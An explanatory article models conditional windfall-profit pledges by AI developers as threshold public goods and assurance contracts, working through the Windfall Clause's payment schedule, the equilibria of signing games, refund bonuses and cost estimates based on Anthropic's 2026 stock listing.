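# Conditional windfall-profit pledges by AI developers, modelled as threshold public goods and assurance contracts

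## The pledge and the two models applied to it

A conditional windfall pledge is a promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away part of any windfall profit it makes from AI. The pledge takes effect only once a set number of competing developers have made it too. A windfall is a profit so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce it, and writers on the subject usually measure it against world economic output. Economic models of threshold public goods and assurance contracts help to predict whether developers would sign. A threshold public good benefits everyone but is provided only if contributions reach a set level, and an assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others sign.

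### From Bostrom's suggestion to the Windfall Clause

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested the first version of the pledge, which was unconditional, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A firm would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling (his example was a trillion dollars a year). Anything above that would go to all of humanity, in equal shares or by some other universal moral rule. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing to make, because a firm is so unlikely to reach the ceiling that its managers and investors ignore the possibility. But if most firms had made the promise, people everywhere would have a claim on whichever firm succeeded.

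The idea then went undeveloped for some years at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers liked it but doubted that company law allowed it. O'Keefe told this history in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). He took up the legal question as an intern in 2018 and concluded that American corporate law permits such a promise. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) then set out the proposal briefly in *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked through its design and the objections to it in a much longer report with the same title.

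O'Keefe and colleagues gave their clause four public aims. The money could support people who lose their work to automation, and it could spread gains that would otherwise go mostly to shareholders. A financial cushion might also make people less inclined to drastic political reactions during rapid economic change. Lastly, a costly promise would strengthen the norm that companies should develop AI for the common good. They also expected the companies to benefit from customer goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. They proposed the clause tentatively, writing that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

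### What a signatory would owe

The clause works like a progressive income tax. Each year a signatory compares its pre-tax profit with gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and pays a higher rate on each successive slice of that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the rates below as an illustration. The dollar figures assume world output of $126.3 trillion, the IMF's 2026 projection at market exchange rates (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

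| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | The same slice in 2026 dollars | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | first $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.263 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.263 trillion to $12.63 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $12.63 trillion | 50% |

A developer that makes a profit of $2 trillion in 2026, or about 1.6% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $126.3 billion. It would owe 1% of the next $1,136.7 billion, which is $11.4 billion, and 20% of the remaining $737 billion, which is $147.4 billion. The total is $158.8 billion, or 7.9% of the year's profit. At a profit of $500 billion the same developer would owe $3.7 billion, and at $5 trillion it would owe $759 billion.

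Because each rate applies only to its own slice of profits, the total owed never jumps, and a signatory always keeps more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% slice so that signatories would make small payments well before a windfall, partly to test the mechanism and partly so that no company could later deny that it had meant to be bound. They used "windfall" only for profits above roughly 1% of world output, and as of 2020 they had found no company in history that had reached that level. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output.

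The clause ties its rates to world output, so the rate a firm pays depends on its profit relative to the size of the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. In today's smaller economy, the firm would owe over 50% more on the same profit.

A pledge that says only "gross world product" is too vague, however, because the amount owed depends heavily on the exchange rates used to measure it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested leaving the measurement to a body such as the World Bank. The choice of body hardly matters: FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, which republishes the World Bank's series, puts 2025 output at $118.35 trillion, against $118.18 trillion from the IMF. But the IMF also values world output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for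 price differences between countries, and on that basis its 2026 projection is $222.8 trillion. The $2 trillion profit would then be less than 1% of world output, and the amount owed would fall about ninefold, from $158.8 billion to about $17.8 billion.

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 1.6 times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. Their formula multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion. Either figure is modest for a large technology company, but both assume the 1% chance. A developer that privately put its chance at 20% would face an expected cost twenty times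 as high, roughly $13 billion to $22 billion.

### The added condition

A signatory's payment under this schedule depends on its own profit and the size of the world economy, not on what other developers do, so it would owe the same amount even if every rival had refused to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that investors choosing between two competing developers might prefer the one with no obligation to give away its windfall, so the clause could shift capital towards the less public-spirited firm. They suggested letting signatories pay in shares instead of cash, so that new investors could hold a class of stock with a prior claim on the windfall.

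A former equity analyst objected to that remedy in the discussion under *FHI Report*, the post that announced the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Investors value a company by the cash they expect from it, the analyst argued, so relabelling the payment changes little if the clause still takes a fixed part of that cash. Exempting all newly issued shares would protect new investors, but a start-up could then issue new shares until the clause covered almost nothing.

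Another reader of the same post proposed a different solution, in which each firm's adoption would depend on adoption by the others. Any single developer is less likely to win than the rest of the field combined, so shareholders might gain by insuring one another against losing. The reader called this "a kind of 'good cartel'", and the reply warned of trouble with antitrust law. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) formalised the condition so that a developer pays only if it earns a windfall and all its competitors have signed.

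The pledge now has two thresholds. The profit trigger is the profit above which a signatory starts to pay, set in the schedule above at 0.1% of world output, or $126 billion. The signature threshold, written k of n, is the number of developers, k, out of a total of n, that must sign before the pledge binds anyone. Bova and colleagues set k equal to n, which is a unanimity rule.

Suppose there are five developers and the signature threshold is four. The $158.8 billion falls due only if at least four sign and one of the signatories earns $2 trillion. If only three sign and one of them earns $2 trillion, it owes nothing because the pledge never came into force. If four sign and the fifth developer earns the $2 trillion, nobody owes anything because the fifth did not sign. If four sign and the most profitable of them earns $100 billion, the pledge is in force but no signatory has reached the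 profit trigger.

### The terms, with one example

The rest of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One example can illustrate all of it. Five farms lie beside a river that floods. A flood bank would cost $30,000 and would save each farm $15,000 in damage. Each farm can either pay $10,000 towards it or pay nothing.

The bank is a *public good* because its builders cannot exclude anyone from the benefit, and one user's benefit does not reduce another's. It protects all five farms, including any that paid nothing. *Free riding* means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it, as a farm does when it keeps its $10,000 and relies on its neighbours' bank.

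The flood bank is a *threshold public good* because half a bank stops no water. The farms get full protection if three of them pay and none if fewer do. The threshold here is an amount of money, whereas in the pledge it is a number of signatures. A farm is *pivotal* when its decision determines whether the good is provided. Here that happens when exactly two of the other four farms are paying, and the farm's $10,000 then brings it $15,000 of protection. If three others were already paying, its money would add nothing, and if only one were, its money would be lost.

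A *dominant strategy* is a choice that serves a player best whatever the others do. The farms have none, because paying is best only for a pivotal farm. If the bank could instead be any height, and every $10,000 spent saved each farm $5,000, a farm that paid would lose $5,000 on its own contribution however many neighbours paid, so not paying would be dominant. Yet if all five paid, each would be $15,000 better off than if none did. People usually mean this problem when they call a public good hard to fund, and a threshold can remove it by making some contributors pivotal.

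A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The original flood bank has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, exactly three farms pay, because a payer who withdrew would save $10,000 but lose $15,000 of protection, and a fourth farm would gain nothing by paying. In the second, no farm pays, because one farm's $10,000 would not build the bank. Every farm prefers the first to the second, but the definition does not determine which the farms will reach or which three will pay.

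An *assurance contract* removes the risk of paying when too few others do. Each farm that signs promises to pay $10,000 if at least three farms sign, and owes nothing otherwise. A farm may still be tempted to free ride, hoping that three neighbours will sign without it.

### Signing while the race is on

In the pledge, AI developers take the place of the farms, and they sign instead of paying. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that credible arrangements for sharing AI's gains are "a public good of sorts" that everyone would like to see but no one finds individually rational to fund. Bova and colleagues likewise start from the problem that the pledge also benefits developers who have not joined.

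But each farm knows that it will owe the same $10,000 as the others, and can see what the bank is worth to its neighbours. A developer that signs the pledge pays only if it wins the race, so its expected cost depends on its position. The firm closest to a windfall has the most to lose by signing, and its signature also matters most to everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues urged speed because signing becomes expensive once a company has a clear prospect of windfall profits, which makes the company less likely to sign.

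Each developer also knows far more about its own systems than about its rivals', so a signature can reveal what a company expects. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that if managers act in their shareholders' interests, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. They meant this to reassure companies worried about seeming boastful. But in a race, a developer that sees its rivals sign may conclude that they are weaker than it had thought, and that its own pledge is therefore likely to cost it more.

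Anyone designing a pledge needs to know whether the reasoning that gets the farms to sign still holds in a race between developers that cannot see each other's capabilities. Bova and colleagues partly addressed this in 2021 by modelling a windfall clause that includes an assurance contract. They compared a pledge that developers choose before anyone's capabilities are known with one they choose after everyone's are public. They said they left out the case in between, where each developer knows only its own capability, because a pledge would then also signal what the developer is hiding, which makes the case harder to analyse.

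## How to tell whether the pledge is a threshold public good

Each farm beside the river could compare the damage it would avoid with the sum it would pay. A developer deciding whether to join the pledge has to make the same comparison, but both amounts are harder to estimate. Its gain depends on what the pledge produces, which could be donated money, less pressure to race, or less hostility from the public and governments.

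### What one more signature adds

The pledge raises money only if the developer that earns the windfall has signed. Suppose there are five developers and a 10% chance that one of them will earn a windfall. If one does, there is a 40% chance that it is the front-runner, 25% that it is the next developer, 15% for each of two others and 5% for the laggard. The winner makes $2 trillion in a year and, under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, owes $158.8 billion. If all five have signed, the expected donation is 10% of that, or $15.9 billion. The front-runner's signature accounts for $6.4 billion of it and the laggard's for $0.8 billion.

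Expected donations therefore rise with the signatories' combined chance of winning, or coverage, and don't jump at any particular number of signatures. Four signatures out of five can mean coverage of 95% if the laggard stays out, or 60% if the front-runner does. Carraro, Brau and Golfetto (2001), in *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements*, similarly assumed that the benefits of agreements to reduce pollution rise with the number of firms that join, and that nobody can completely exclude the firms that don't. Nobody can exclude an unsigned developer from the benefits of donated money either, but it may not value them much, because the money goes to the public and the developer gains only as far as it cares about the causes.

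The amount also depends on how concentrated the profits are. A single signatory that earned $3.6 trillion would owe $479 billion. Three signatories that earned $1.2 trillion each would owe $32 billion in total, because none would earn enough to reach the 20% rate.

The pledge could also make the race safer. Developers can move faster by skimping on safety, and the more they stand to gain by winning, the more tempting that becomes. Under a pledge, the winner keeps less and the losers share in the benefits of the donations. Even one signature has some effect, because the signatory has less to gain from winning, and its rivals have less to lose if it wins, provided they would rather see the money go to the pledge's causes than stay with a competitor.

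Here too, some signatures matter more than others. In the model Bova and colleagues used, when everyone's capabilities are public, the winner's level of safety depends on its lead over the second-placed developer, so a signature from a developer far behind would change little. A developer that doesn't sign still benefits from a safer race, since a disaster would hurt it too, and it would keep its whole windfall if it won.

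The goodwill a developer earns by signing the pledge is partly a private benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. A developer that stays out of the pledge gets no such saving, so this benefit is not a public good and needs no threshold. But it does tempt developers to sign for the credit while expecting the pledge never to come into force.

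Laws usually apply to a whole industry, so relief from hostile regulation is closer to a public good. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes cases in which a group of firms forestalls regulation and firms outside the group also escape it. How much signing helps to avert such regulation depends on what people object to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that fears of more scrutiny of AI, particularly over data-centre construction, rose after the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections. A promise about distant profits offers little to people who object to a data centre near their homes.

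O'Keefe and colleagues expected the pledge to make the wider public worry less about AI, because people would know they would share in any windfall, even if none ever came. But people would have less reason to feel reassured if the front-runner had not signed. Governments may not welcome the money. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

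### Production thresholds and contract thresholds

The flood bank has a *production threshold*, a level of contributions below which the good does not exist, whatever the farms agree among themselves. A *contract threshold* is a clause that cancels everyone's promise if too few sign, and its drafters can choose any number. We can tell the two apart by asking what a smaller number of contributors would still achieve without the clause. Two farms would still have no flood bank, whereas two developers would still produce a donation if either won, and would somewhat reduce the pressure to race.

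The only threshold the pledge certainly has is the one in the contract. For the pledge to have a production threshold too, something outside the contract would have to make the first few signatures worthless.

A government could do this by promising to drop a planned windfall tax for the whole industry if at least four of the five developers signed. With only three signatures, the tax would go ahead. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled a similar threat, in which an entire industry faces an emissions tax unless it meets environmental goals voluntarily. They found that a subgroup of firms has an incentive to join even though the rest ride free. Firms that cut pollution can make up for those that don't by cutting more, but signatories to a windfall pledge cannot make up for a missing front-runner, because if the front-runner wins, the signatories owe nothing,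 however much they promised.

The race would have a production threshold if investors and staff deserted the signatories so completely that a single unsigned developer could take the lead and restore the full pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors will spread their money across the large AI companies, although momentum will still matter at the margins. This gives some reason to doubt that investors, at least, would desert so completely, because an investor who owns part of every developer has less reason to punish one for signing.

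Developers seem to believe in a production threshold for measures more drastic than a pledge, such as slowing development. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed documents for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from them that the company will not slow its development alone and sees little use in slowing unless the whole industry does. But a developer that slows down loses its competitive position at once, whereas a pledge takes no money from it until it earns a windfall.

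The distinction matters most when too few developers sign. If only two farms are willing to pay, they lose nothing by giving up, because they could not have built the bank. If the five developers have a unanimity rule and only the laggard refuses, they lose $15.1 billion of expected donations that the other four could have produced. If those four still prefer a smaller pledge to none, they will want to sign a new one without the laggard. A laggard that foresees this will not consider its signature pivotal. A contract threshold therefore works like a natural one only if developers believe that the others would refuse a smaller pledge.

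The pledge also differs from the bank above the threshold. A fifth developer's signature adds to the coverage even when four were enough, whereas a fourth farm's $10,000 adds nothing to a finished bank. But the fifth developer would bear the whole cost of that addition, so the clause gives it no reason to sign.

### What a signature costs

Unlike a farm, which pays a fixed sum now, a signatory pays later, if at all. Once the pledge is in force, its expected cost is the chance of a windfall multiplied by the signatory's chance of winning it and by the sum it would owe. The table applies this to the front-runner and the laggard from the example above, with payments discounted at 10% a year.

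| | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a windfall | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of winning it | 40% | 5% |
| Sum owed by the winner | $158.8 billion | $158.8 billion |
| Expected cost if the winner pays once, immediately | $6.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Expected cost if the winner pays once, in ten years | $2.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Expected cost if the winner pays every year, starting in ten years | $26.9 billion | $3.4 billion |

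The front-runner and the laggard have signed the same terms, but the front-runner's cost is eight times the laggard's in every case. A developer's position can also change quickly. In June 2026, Axios put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. It warned that the lead could be fleeting.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that developers with a better chance of a windfall might promise less. The front-runner would have to pledge $19.9 billion instead of $158.8 billion for its expected cost to match the laggard's. Matching all five developers' expected costs to the laggard's would cut expected donations from $15.9 billion to $4 billion, because the developers most likely to pay would get the largest reductions.

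A signatory may lose less than the sum it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that a developer with a windfall and no pledge might not keep it all, since mass unemployment and concentrated wealth could lead governments to tax or seize it. To the extent that the pledge replaces a tax, it costs the developer nothing extra.

### Whether signing early is still cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a developer should judge the cost of the pledge when it signs, not when it pays. They compared the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, a year when investors valued the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg gained over $5.3 billion before tax by exercising them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been excessive pay for a company so small, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, because so large a gain was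 unlikely. A pledge likewise has a low expected cost while a windfall is unlikely. The developer can also gain goodwill from the day it signs, while any payment comes later, when the same amount of money is worth less.

This argument depends on how unlikely the windfall is, and O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a chance of only 1%. Nolan (2026) later reported, in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was more than $30 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and that SpaceX had recently put its own at $28.5 trillion. To make a profit of 1% of world output, Anthropic would need about a fifth of that market at a 20% profit margin.

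But a total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it made every sale it conceivably could, not a forecast. Nolan quoted an investment newsletter's editor who called the $30 trillion figure absurd, and a venture investor who expected professionals to look at nearer targets. One such target was Anthropic's reported ambition to reach almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Even if all of that were profit, Anthropic would owe only about $0.7 billion a year under the schedule. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which works out to an adjusted operating profit of about $7.4 billion a year, or a seventeenth of the profit trigger.

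Anthropic's share price gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought a windfall was. On 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, the shares rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion. At a 10% discount rate, profits of $2 trillion a year, starting in ten years and continuing forever, would be worth about $8.5 trillion today. Even if investors were paying only for the chance of such profits, the closing price would imply only a 20% chance of them.

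If half the price reflected ordinary profits, the implied chance would be 10%, and signing would have an expected cost of about $67 billion, not far below the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by listing. If nine-tenths of the price reflected ordinary profits, the chance would be 2% and the cost about $13 billion. These figures ignore taxes and growth, and CBS News quoted a comment about "wildly different opinions" of Anthropic's future profitability. But even the lower figure is about twenty times the $649 million O'Keefe and colleagues calculated. Signing may still have been cheap for a laggard in late 2026, but probably not for a front-runner.

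If the chance of a windfall doubles, a signatory's expected cost doubles, but so do the expected donations and the expected benefit of a safer race, so the pledge need not become a worse deal. Bova and colleagues accordingly found that if joining makes developers better off, it does so however likely they think transformative AI is. The goodwill a developer gains by signing, however, need not grow with the chance of a windfall. A developer that signs mainly for goodwill should therefore sign while a windfall still looks unlikely, whereas one that wants a safer race has to compare that benefit with its own chance of having to pay.

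### Questions to ask about a particular pledge

The threshold model fits a pledge well if the answer to all of these questions is yes.

1. Does a developer that refuses to sign still get most of the benefit? If not, the pledge is closer to an ordinary business decision, and each developer can weigh its own gain against its own cost.
2. Would too few signatures achieve nothing? This has to be true either because of how the good works or because the signatories would really abandon the pledge if they fell one short.
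3. Does the benefit depend on how many developers sign, and not on which ones? If the front-runner matters most, the pledge should require its signature by name or set a minimum for coverage.
4. Does each developer whose signature is necessary gain more from the pledge than its own expected cost? If the front-runner does not, making it pivotal will not persuade it to sign.

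## How to work out who signs when no one is racing

Suppose a pledge fits the threshold model and the developers are not racing, so each knows where it and its rivals stand. Five identical developers decide at the same time whether to sign a pledge that needs three signatures. If the pledge comes into force, all five gain a benefit worth 3, and each signatory bears a cost of 1. If it doesn't, nobody gains anything.

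We can convert these units to dollars using the earlier case of a 10% chance of a windfall on which the winner would owe $158.8 billion. If the five developers are equally likely to win it, signing costs each an expected $3.2 billion, and the benefit is worth $9.5 billion to each. We assume a benefit large enough to make signing worthwhile; it is not an estimate of what real developers would gain.

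### If signatories pay even when the pledge fails

In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed a game in which each person contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and the good is provided only if enough people contribute. They compared a version in which contributors lose their money if the attempt fails with one in which they get it back. A conditional pledge resembles the version with refunds, because signatories owe nothing if too few sign. The version without refunds is closer to developers binding themselves one by one and hoping that enough others follow.

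Without refunds, the game has the same two kinds of equilibrium as the flood bank, one in which exactly three developers sign and one in which nobody does. Any of the ten possible trios could be the one that signs. When three sign, each of them ends up with 2 and each free rider with 3, so every developer would like to be one of the two that stay out.

If the developers can't agree on who will sign, each has to guess what the others will do. The simplest way to represent this is to suppose that each signs with the same probability, p. A developer leaves its choice to chance only if signing and refusing are worth the same to it, and this indifference condition gives us p. As Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, set it out, a contribution changes the outcome only when the contributor is pivotal. Here that means that exactly two of the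 other four developers sign, which happens with probability 6p²(1 − p)². The signature is then worth 3, and it costs 1 whatever happens, so the developer is indifferent when

3 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 1.

This equation has two solutions, p = 0.38 and p = 0.62. The pledge succeeds 28% of the time at the lower probability and 72% of the time at the higher one.

The lower solution is a tipping point. If each developer thinks each rival is less than 38% likely to sign, signing isn't worthwhile, and the probability falls until nobody signs. If they think the probability is slightly above 38%, signing is worthwhile, and the probability rises to 62%. It stops there because, above 62%, three others are too likely to sign anyway for a developer to gain by signing.

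More developers make the problem worse, because each has more rivals to rely on. Nöldeke and Peña proved that, without refunds, the chance of success in the best equilibrium of this kind falls as the group grows. If seven developers faced the same three-signature threshold, no value of p would satisfy the indifference condition. They could still succeed by agreeing on three signatories, but if each had to guess what the others would do, none would sign.

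### What a refund changes

With a refund, a signatory pays only if at least two others also sign. Compared with refusing, signing now gains a developer 2 when exactly two others sign, because the pledge would otherwise fail. It loses the developer 1 when three or four others sign, because the pledge would have succeeded anyway. When fewer than two others sign, it makes no difference. The developer is therefore indifferent when

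2 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

If we divide both sides by p²(1 − p)² and write r for p/(1 − p), we get r² + 4r − 12 = 0. The only positive solution is r = 2, so each developer signs with probability 2/3. At least three of the five sign 79% of the time.

The refund raises the chance of success from 72% to 79% and removes the tipping point, because signing is now the better choice whenever the others' probability of signing is between zero and 2/3. A developer that thinks its rivals will probably refuse, but isn't certain, should still sign. With seven developers, the pledge succeeds 68% of the time with refunds, but without them it had no chance unless the developers agreed on who would sign.

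But nobody signing is still an equilibrium. If a developer is sure that the other four will refuse, signing would cost it nothing but also achieve nothing, so it has no reason to sign. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that when people don't randomise their choices, adding refunds preserves every existing equilibrium and can create new ones. In the example, refunds create five, in each of which only one developer signs and the pledge fails.

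### When every signature is necessary

Now suppose the pledge has a unanimity rule, so it needs all five signatures. If the other four sign, a developer gains 2 by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of the other four refuses, the developer gets nothing either way. Signing is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning never worse than refusing and sometimes better. A developer can no longer free ride, because the pledge can't come into force without its signature.

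This result also depends on the refund. If signatories had to pay regardless, a developer would lose 1 whenever any rival refused. It would sign only if it thought each of the others was at least 76% likely to sign.

Even with the refund, the unanimity rule produces 26 equilibria in which the pledge fails and one in which it succeeds. Whenever two or more developers refuse, none can rescue the pledge alone, so none has a reason to change its mind. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, counted more than 33 million equilibria for a group of 25. He also pointed out that if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, pessimism becomes self-fulfilling, because someone who expects the others to refuse would rather stay at home.

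Signing might involve legal work and some awkward conversations with investors. Suppose this costs a developer 0.05 units, or about $160 million, even if the pledge fails. With a threshold of three, the developer should still sign if it thinks each rival has only a 7% chance of signing. Under a unanimity rule, it needs to think each has a 40% chance, because its signature is worth nothing unless all four sign. Unanimity removes the temptation to free ride but makes each developer rely much more on the others. Drafters of treaties with minimum-participation rules face the same trade-off.

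### Letting developers choose how much to pledge

A developer could also have more than two choices. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let people contribute any amount towards a streetlight. The light goes up if the contributions cover its cost, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. In a similar pledge, each developer would name its pledged share, the fraction of the windfall it would give away, and the pledge would take effect only if the shares added up to a target. When all developers are equally likely to win, expected donations are proportional to the sum of their shares.

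If the target equalled the total that three signatories would have given in the original game, the five developers could reach it by each pledging three-fifths as much, at a cost of 0.6 each. Every developer would then be pivotal, because the total would only just reach the target. If one tried to free ride by cutting its share even a little, the whole pledge would lapse.

Bagnoli and Lipman proved that people will provide a good that is worth more to them in total than it costs, if they avoid choices that could never serve them well and allow for small mistakes by others. In one of their examples, a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay for the light alone. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that the light will be built only if they offer at least 0.4. An offer of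 0.4 costs nothing if the light isn't built, so neither has a reason to offer less, which rules out the equilibria without a streetlight.

However, the result doesn't determine how much each developer pays. Five developers could split the target equally, or one could bear a cost of 2 and the other four 0.25 each. Each would prefer its rivals to pledge more. The proof also assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman warned that people without this knowledge may contribute too little, because each has to weigh a smaller contribution against a greater risk of failure.

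The pledge must also lapse completely if it misses its target. Suppose the two neighbours could have one light for 1 or two lights for 2.3, and each values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth having, but if the neighbours have raised 2.3, one of them must have offered more than 1. If that neighbour takes back 1, the remaining 1.3 still pays for one light, so the neighbour saves 1 and loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7.

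A pledge that fell back to lower rates when the developers promised too little would create the same temptation. Its drafters might want the fallback because a smaller pledge would still raise some money, but the fallback would weaken each developer's reason to promise its full share. Bagnoli and Lipman suggested raising the money in rounds instead. The neighbours would first fund one light and then try to fund the second, stopping as soon as a round fell short. Developers could agree on a small share first and a larger one later.

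### Paying signatories if the pledge fails

A refund removes the cost of signing a pledge that fails, but gives a developer no reason to sign one it expects to fail. Tabarrok proposed a refund bonus to provide that reason. An entrepreneur offers a contract to every member of a group. If too few accept, the entrepreneur pays each person who did. If enough accept, they pay the entrepreneur, who provides the good.

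Tabarrok called this a dominant assurance contract because, when it requires everyone to accept, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. Under a unanimity rule with a bonus of 0.5, a developer that signs gets 2 if all the others sign and 0.5 if any of them refuses, whereas a developer that refuses gets nothing. All five therefore sign, so the sponsor never pays the bonus. The bonus can be very small, as long as it exceeds any cost of signing.

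When the threshold is lower than the number of developers, signing is no longer dominant. With five developers and a threshold of three, a developer that expects three others to sign still does better by free riding. A bonus rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs, because any developer could then sign alone and collect 0.5. But it barely affects how often the pledge succeeds when each developer is guessing what the others will do, as the table shows for this case.

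| Bonus for each signatory if the pledge fails | Chance that each developer signs | Chance that the pledge succeeds | Sponsor's expected payment | Extra expected donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 79.0% | none | none |
| 0.5 ($1.6 billion) | 68.0% | 81.0% | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 1 ($3.2 billion) | 69.1% | 82.5% | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2 ($6.4 billion) | 70.9% | 84.8% | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion |

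The effect is small because the developers were already signing two-thirds of the time. A signatory collects the bonus only if fewer than two of its four rivals sign, which happens just 11% of the time at that rate, so a bonus of 0.5 raises the expected payoff from signing by less than 0.06. As the others sign more often, each developer's signature is also more likely to be unnecessary.

In every row, the sponsor expects to pay more in bonuses than the pledge gains in donations. If the developers would sign two-thirds of the time without a bonus, the sponsor would do better to give the money directly to the pledge's causes. The bonus is worth offering only if there is a real chance that none of them would sign without it.

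*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) adapts the idea to contributions of any size. If the total falls short of the threshold, contributors get their money back and share a fixed pool in proportion to what they offered. The total can't fall short in equilibrium, because someone could always claim more of the pool by offering a little more. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (Chandra, Gujar and Narahari, 2016) gives the limits of this result, and we can derive those limits from the five-developer example.

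Suppose the developers' shares just reach the target, at a total cost of 3, and one developer bears a cost of x. It gains 3 − x from the pledge. If it cut its share slightly, the pledge would fail, and it would collect about x/3 of the pool, B. It therefore keeps its promise only if 3 − x is at least Bx/3, which means x can't exceed 9/(3 + B). With a pool of 12, the limit is 0.6, so the five developers can reach the target only by splitting the cost equally. With a larger pool there is no equilibrium, because some developer would always gain by making the pledge fail.

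But a pool of 12 comes to $38 billion, four times the cost of the pledge. In theory the sponsor never pays it, but the developers have to believe that it would. A smaller pool would still keep the total from falling short, though the developers would have to agree among themselves on how to divide it.

### Who would fund the bonus, and who would sign for it

In Tabarrok's model, the entrepreneur risks having to pay the bonus because it can charge for the good. The sponsor of a windfall pledge has no such income, since the donations go to the public. It would have to be a foundation, a government or the developers themselves. If each developer put a deposit into the pool, those that refused to sign could forfeit theirs to those that signed. But a developer that doesn't want to sign the pledge has little reason to pay the deposit, so the problem of getting developers to sign would become one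 of getting them to pay deposits.

The sponsor can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody signs by offering a bonus slightly larger than what a developer loses by signing a pledge that fails. If that loss is $160 million, the sponsor would risk little more than $320 million, because with a threshold of three, at most two signatories can collect the bonus. A large foundation or a government could afford that.

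The required bonus would be much larger if investors responded to signing by pushing down a developer's share price. A 0.1% fall in Anthropic's share price after its first day of trading would have cost its shareholders about $1.7 billion. Shareholders should recover some of that loss once the pledge has failed, but a developer's managers might not want to count on it.

Developers also have to trust the sponsor to pay. Tabarrok assumed that the courts would enforce the contract, just as they would make a lottery pay its prizes. The sponsor could reassure developers by placing the money with a third party before anyone signs.

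There is little practical experience with refund bonuses. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) could name only a recent crowdfunding site and the private city of Próspera in Honduras as users in *Signaling Quality*. They suggested that entrepreneurs may be short of cash or reluctant to risk it before earning revenue, but thought unfamiliarity was probably the greater obstacle.

If the pledge is worth more to a developer than it costs, signing for the sake of the bonus does no harm, since the bonus is meant to attract such signatures. The problem is developers that would rather the pledge failed. Suppose the pledge is worth only 0.8 to each developer, less than its cost of 1. Tabarrok's analysis implies that exactly two will sign. They each collect the bonus of 0.5, while the other three stay out because a third signature would bring the pledge into force. The sponsor pays $3.2 billion in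 total, and the pledge still fails.

A reluctant developer that signs will be bound if enough others sign too, so it can sign safely only if it is confident that the pledge will fail. Under a unanimity rule, it can be confident of this if it knows that one rival will certainly refuse. The sponsor would then owe a bonus to all four developers other than the one that refused. The sponsor may not be able to tell in advance which firms are unwilling.

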